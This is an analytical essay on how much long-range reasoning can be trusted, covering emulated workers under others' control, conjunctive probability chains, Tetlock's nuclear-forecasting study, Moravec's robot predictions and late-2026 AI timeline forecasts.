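Whether a simulated person is subordinate depends on who can stop, copy or change them, and for what purpose. Bostrom compares simulators to gods, since they can see everything in the simulated world and override its laws. People in such a world would be completely subordinate to their simulators. The simulators might be subordinate too, if they are living in somebody else's simulation.

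Other computed people would have no simulator outside their universe. Wolpert uses "simulation hypothesis" broadly enough to include a universe that a computer could reproduce, even though nobody is doing so. In a universe that simulated itself, the simulators and the simulated would be the same people. He also imagines a simulator who runs our universe in encrypted form and then loses the key. The simulator could still switch the program off, but could no longer understand anything that happened in it.

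An employer could control an emulated worker in ways that it could not control a biological one. For example, it could copy the worker before a pay negotiation, try 1,000 different offers on 1,000 copies, and then offer the original the lowest pay that any copy had accepted. The original would remember only one conversation. The employer could also restart a tired worker from a copy saved that morning, or delete a worker who had learned something inconvenient.

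Emulations with their own computers could avoid all this. Those that had to rent computers might use the kind of encryption Wolpert describes, which lets a computer work on data without being able to read it. The owner of the hardware could no longer secretly question copies of them or make precise changes to their minds. But the owner could still cut off the power, so the emulations would also need a law against that and someone willing to enforce it.

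## How far long-range reasoning can be trusted

Emulations will need a law against cutting off their power only if a long series of events happens first, and none of them has happened yet. Claims about chips or starlight need far fewer assumptions. Arguments about the far future often combine both kinds of claim, so it helps to ask what each can establish.

### Limits, designs, curves and stories

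Physical limits support the most dependable claims anyone can make about the year one million, because they don't depend on what anybody wants. However clever future minds become, no message will cross the Milky Way in less than about 100,000 years, and an ordinary chip at room temperature will not erase more than $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits per joule. People can still misapply a limit. For example, Jordan's quantum system showed that a supposed speed limit on computing applies only to some ways of computing. A limit also doesn't determine which of the outcomes it allows will happen, so the Sun's capacity to power $10^{28}$ brain-equivalents is no evidence that anybody will run them.

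A design can show that something is possible. Drexler calls the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can build yet *exploratory engineering*. Someone who doesn't have to build or sell the machine can choose simple parts and leave large safety margins. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could travel into space, and the first satellite went up 54 years later. His equations were right, but he couldn't have predicted from them that two rival superpowers would pay for the rockets.

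Armstrong and Sandberg's work on intergalactic probes belongs to the same tradition. Their main conclusion holds even if the replicator weighs 17 million times as much as they hoped. But even a large margin protects only against errors in things the designer thought about, and Armstrong and Sandberg largely overlooked the waste heat on Mercury.

A curve fitted to past growth shows what will happen if the causes of that growth continue. Different curves can fit the same record about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence unless we can also explain what caused the growth. Davidson's explanation of population growth was therefore more useful than Roodman's curve.

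Scenarios show that a set of events can fit together. The best-known recent one, *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research. Each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole story, even when it makes the story more convincing. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledges in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but thinks detail is worthwhile because it produces specific hypotheses.

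### How a long chain loses force

The claim that people will become subordinate computations, in its version about hosted emulations, needs at least six things to be true:

1. A computer can reproduce a human mind.
2. Researchers learn to capture enough of a brain's detail.
3. People go ahead and do it on a large scale.
4. Emulations are worth running even when purpose-built AI is available.
5. Somebody else controls the terms on which they run.
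6. No law or revolt ends the arrangement.

If a chain has six steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of $0.7^6$, or about 12%. Someone could find every step likely and still have to conclude that the outcome is unlikely.

| Chance of each step | After 3 steps | After 6 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
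| 70% | 34% | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 2% | 0.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also mislead when the steps are connected. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, he put Trump's chances at about 2%, and Trump won. One upset doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly connected, because whatever carried a candidate through the early ones would also help him in the later ones.

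The effect of such connections can be large. Imagine two equally likely kinds of world. In one, technology advances easily and each of six steps has a 95% chance. In the other, each has a 45% chance. Every step still averages 70%, but the probability of the whole chain is

$$\frac{0.95^6 + 0.45^6}{2} \approx 37\%$$

which is three times the naive answer. The error comes from treating each 70% as if the earlier steps gave no information about the later ones.

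Splitting up a claim can also hide other routes to the same result. If three independent routes each had a 12% chance, at least one would succeed about 32% of the time. Alternative routes matter a good deal for a broad outcome such as the loss of human control, which could result from misaligned machines, concentrated power or gradual dependence. They matter less for a specific outcome such as hosted emulation.

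Connections between steps can also make a claim less likely. Fast progress in AI would help researchers map and model brains, which makes step 2 more likely. But it would also produce better purpose-built workers, which makes step 4 less likely. So there is no general rule for whether to adjust the probability of a long chain up or down, and the only remedy is to work out how each step affects the others.

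Even so, writing the steps down is useful. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, imagine two people in 1997 who each see an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One gives the regime only a 20% chance of surviving, but a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does. The other reverses the two numbers. They agree on the answer for opposite reasons, and discussing the steps could correct both. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006.

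### The record of long forecasts

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, examined old forecasts to see how often they came true, but found surprisingly little evidence. Some were precise enough to check, such as a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when the actual figure was about 370. Others were too vague. A 1964 forecast expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count.

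Most of the old forecasters didn't say how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, their confidence was well judged if they gave each prediction a 50% chance, but far too high if they gave each 90%. Researchers also rarely have a simple method to compare the forecasts with, so they can't tell whether the forecasters showed skill or picked easy questions. Few of the original studies included a plan to check the results. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but its results were also hard to learn from. Collections of famous hits or failures are even less informative, because whoever compiles them can choose the examples.

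Tetlock's study avoids several of these problems, though it is small. In 1988 and 1997, the researchers asked 13 and then 34 people to estimate the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change. By 2022 the researchers could check nearly everything. They used the Brier score, which for each forecast is

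$$(f - x)^2$$

where $f$ is the probability given, and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists forecast more accurately than the other well-educated participants, with average scores of 0.034 and 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, expertise made no detectable difference. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors grew with time for both subjects, but about 2.5 times as fast for borders. If the trend continued, border forecasts a little more than 50 years ahead would be no better than a coin toss.

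The nuclear result is impressive because the participants spent only about a minute on each country. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion paper, reports that specialists ranked countries by risk very well even 25 years ahead. The paper suggests that the forecasters were unusually good and the questions fairly easy. For example, it took no special insight to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues chose to ask about things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

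The study also asked about the risk of nuclear war over the next ten years and the next century. If an event has a constant probability $f$ in each period, its chance of happening at least once in $T$ periods is $1-(1-f)^T$. Nuclear specialists gave war a 5% chance in ten years, which compounds to 40% over a century and matches their century estimate. The other participants gave it 13% in ten years, which compounds to 75%, but they said only 42%. The specialists were consistent, but nobody can check their century figure until 2097. If a war had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse than the other participants because they had given it a lower probability.

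Twenty-five years, though long in politics, is a very small part of a long-run trajectory. The study supports modest trust in specialists who understand a slow process with well-known causes, such as nuclear proliferation, where they know what it takes to build a bomb. Machine intelligence has changed much faster, and its specialists, like everyone else, have no earlier cases to learn from.

### Moravec's robots, thirty years later

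One long-range forecast about intelligent machines is specific enough to check against what happened. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), Moravec predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade. He had given the same dates in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). Computing power is given in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

| Dates | Computing power | New ability | Result by 2026 |
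|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Seeing, handling and moving around in everyday places | Computing on time, robots late |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Learning from reward and punishment | Computing early, learning mostly in laboratories |
| 2020–2030 | 1 million | Simulating the world before acting | Computing early, ability partly achieved |
| 2030–2040 | 30 million | Reasoning at a human level | Computing early, much of the reasoning already here but outside robots |

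Moravec forecast hardware very well, and if anything too cautiously. A \$700 graphics card from 2020 performs about 30 trillion arithmetic operations a second. If each operation counts as one instruction, which is a generous assumption, the card matches his figure for human-scale computing ten years earlier than he predicted.

His predictions about the robots themselves fared much worse. He expected machines of the 2000s to cook particular meals, tune up cars and eventually clean houses. Instead, households could buy the Roomba, which only vacuumed floors. In 2010 a research robot at Berkeley could fold towels, but took about 25 minutes per towel. He also suggested that learning robots might become the largest industry on Earth, but nothing close to that had happened by 2020.

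His forecast for the third generation has partly come true. Driverless taxis predict what other road users will do, and in 2019 OpenAI used simulated practice to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. It is too early to judge his prediction, made in a 1995 *Wired* interview and recorded by Elon University, that by 2040 "there will be no job people can do better than robots".

Moravec's biggest mistake was about the order of events. He thought the fastest progress on the hardest problems would come from robots that gained abilities roughly as animals had, with human-level reasoning arriving last, though he expected the ordinary AI industry to keep improving at reasoning in the meantime. But machines became good at reasoning mainly by training on human writing, well before they could reliably tidy a kitchen. His extrapolation of computing power was sound because a large industry kept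 working to make it true. Nothing similar supported his inference from computing power to particular abilities, and forecasts that use effective compute to predict when machines will reach a given level of intelligence make a similar inference.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they concern different things. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

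| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
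| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |

A survey by the research group AI Impacts, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), asked researchers when each of two milestones would have an even chance of being reached. One was machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other was machines being able to do every job. Machines that could do the first could also do the second, so the two mean nearly the same thing. Yet the researchers' answers are 56 years apart, so at least one of them can't reflect a considered belief. The response rate was 10%, and the survey probably underrepresented people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

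The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the date implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The form of a question can also confuse readers. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that some published "probabilities" were predictions of how many panelists would later choose a given answer, and the institute corrected its wording.

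Different definitions explain part of the gap. AI could replace AI researchers well before it can do every office job, let alone every physical one, so the 2027 and 2098 dates needn't contradict each other. But the AI Futures Project and the panel do disagree. The project's standard of beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is at least as demanding as the panel's, and its forecasters give AI a 35–65% chance of meeting it before 2028.

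The November forecast followed a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Both estimates are newer and stronger than the 2026 measurements of the research loop discussed earlier. But they concern one company and depend on judgement. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

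These forecasts can also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in August, but their expectations then changed sharply in November because of a single report. Forecasters should change their minds in response to important evidence, but changes this large suggest that their earlier uncertainty ranges were too narrow.

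Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in messy everyday work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. He bases this on data from inside OpenAI and Google. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated it most, while AI company leaders slightly overestimated it.

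Todd's result is a good reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late. It is a weaker reason to accept 2027, because Naam could be right that the measures that improved so quickly don't predict performance on real work well. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, takes a middle position and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. None of these forecasts covers where humans will stand in 3000, though an early date would leave less time to influence it.

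### Deciding without a date

Even when the future is very uncertain, we can still make conditional claims about it. If every round of AI improvement takes at least a month, capability can't become infinite in finite time. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse if the tasks that only humans can do run out. These claims don't depend on predicting dates, and people can use them to decide what to investigate.

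People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about the odds. Suppose the burden of preparing for very capable AI arriving before 2030 is 10% of the harm of being caught unprepared. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 10%, so someone who puts it at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% should make the same choice. If the burden were 40% of the harm, they should choose differently, and the forecast would be worth arguing about. Zvi applies a similar test to plans, rejecting both those that need more time than 2027 allows and those that fail if AI takes longer.

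Choices that can't be undone are harder. Safety research that turns out to be premature wastes money, but a permanent constitution for the galaxy could lock in a mistake. When forecasts disagree this much, there is a strong case for steps that can be reversed if later evidence counts against them.

For that approach to work, somebody has to watch for the evidence, and some obvious indicators would change too late. Wages may rise until shortly before they fall, and world growth may look normal until an automated sector has become large. Regularly measuring how fast research goes with and without AI would give earlier warning. Detailed scenarios also help because people can compare them with events, though events may be behind a scenario on one measure and ahead of it on another. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's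 numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later raised to 75%. By November, they and their colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

AI may improve forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. They are still unproven on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the chance of some later event, and these questions matter most for decisions about the far future. A machine's thousand-year forecast would also take just as long to check as a person's.

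### Whether anyone can know the far effects of an act

A deeper objection is that nobody can know whether an action today makes the far future better or worse. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman illustrated this with a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. Sparing her seems obviously good, but one of her distant descendants is Hitler. Every ordinary act changes who meets whom and which children are born, so its unforeseen effects may be far larger than the foreseen ones. On this view, people should concentrate on the near term, a position Baum and colleagues considered and rejected.

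The philosopher Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many such effects give no reason to act either way. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and nobody in her time had any reason to think one more likely than the other. We can reasonably treat such possibilities as cancelling out. Greaves thought the difficulty remained where we have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them.

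Many effects also fade. If each century had a 10% chance of erasing what some act achieved, the chance that anything was left after 10,000 years would be

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.003\%$$

Nearly all acts have little predictable effect on the far future. The exceptions are those whose effects don't fade. Extinction is the clearest case, because no later event brings the species back. If everyone dies in this century, there will be no people in a million years, and we can know this without predicting what they would otherwise have done. A successful lock-in would be another case.

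This reply seems right about extinction itself, but it doesn't always show what to do. A pause in AI development might prevent a disaster by giving researchers time to make AI safe, but it might also let a more reckless developer take the lead. Both arguments are plausible, so this is the kind of case that Greaves considered unsolved. Also, survival is good only if the lives that follow are worth living, and some lock-ins could be worse than extinction.

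Refusing to think about the far future wouldn't avoid the problem, since our choices would still affect it. People could choose on near-term grounds instead, and these are enough to justify reducing the risk of extinction, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill the eight billion people now alive. Our ignorance of the far future is a stronger objection to projects whose only benefit lies thousands of years away, such as deciding today how to divide up the stars.
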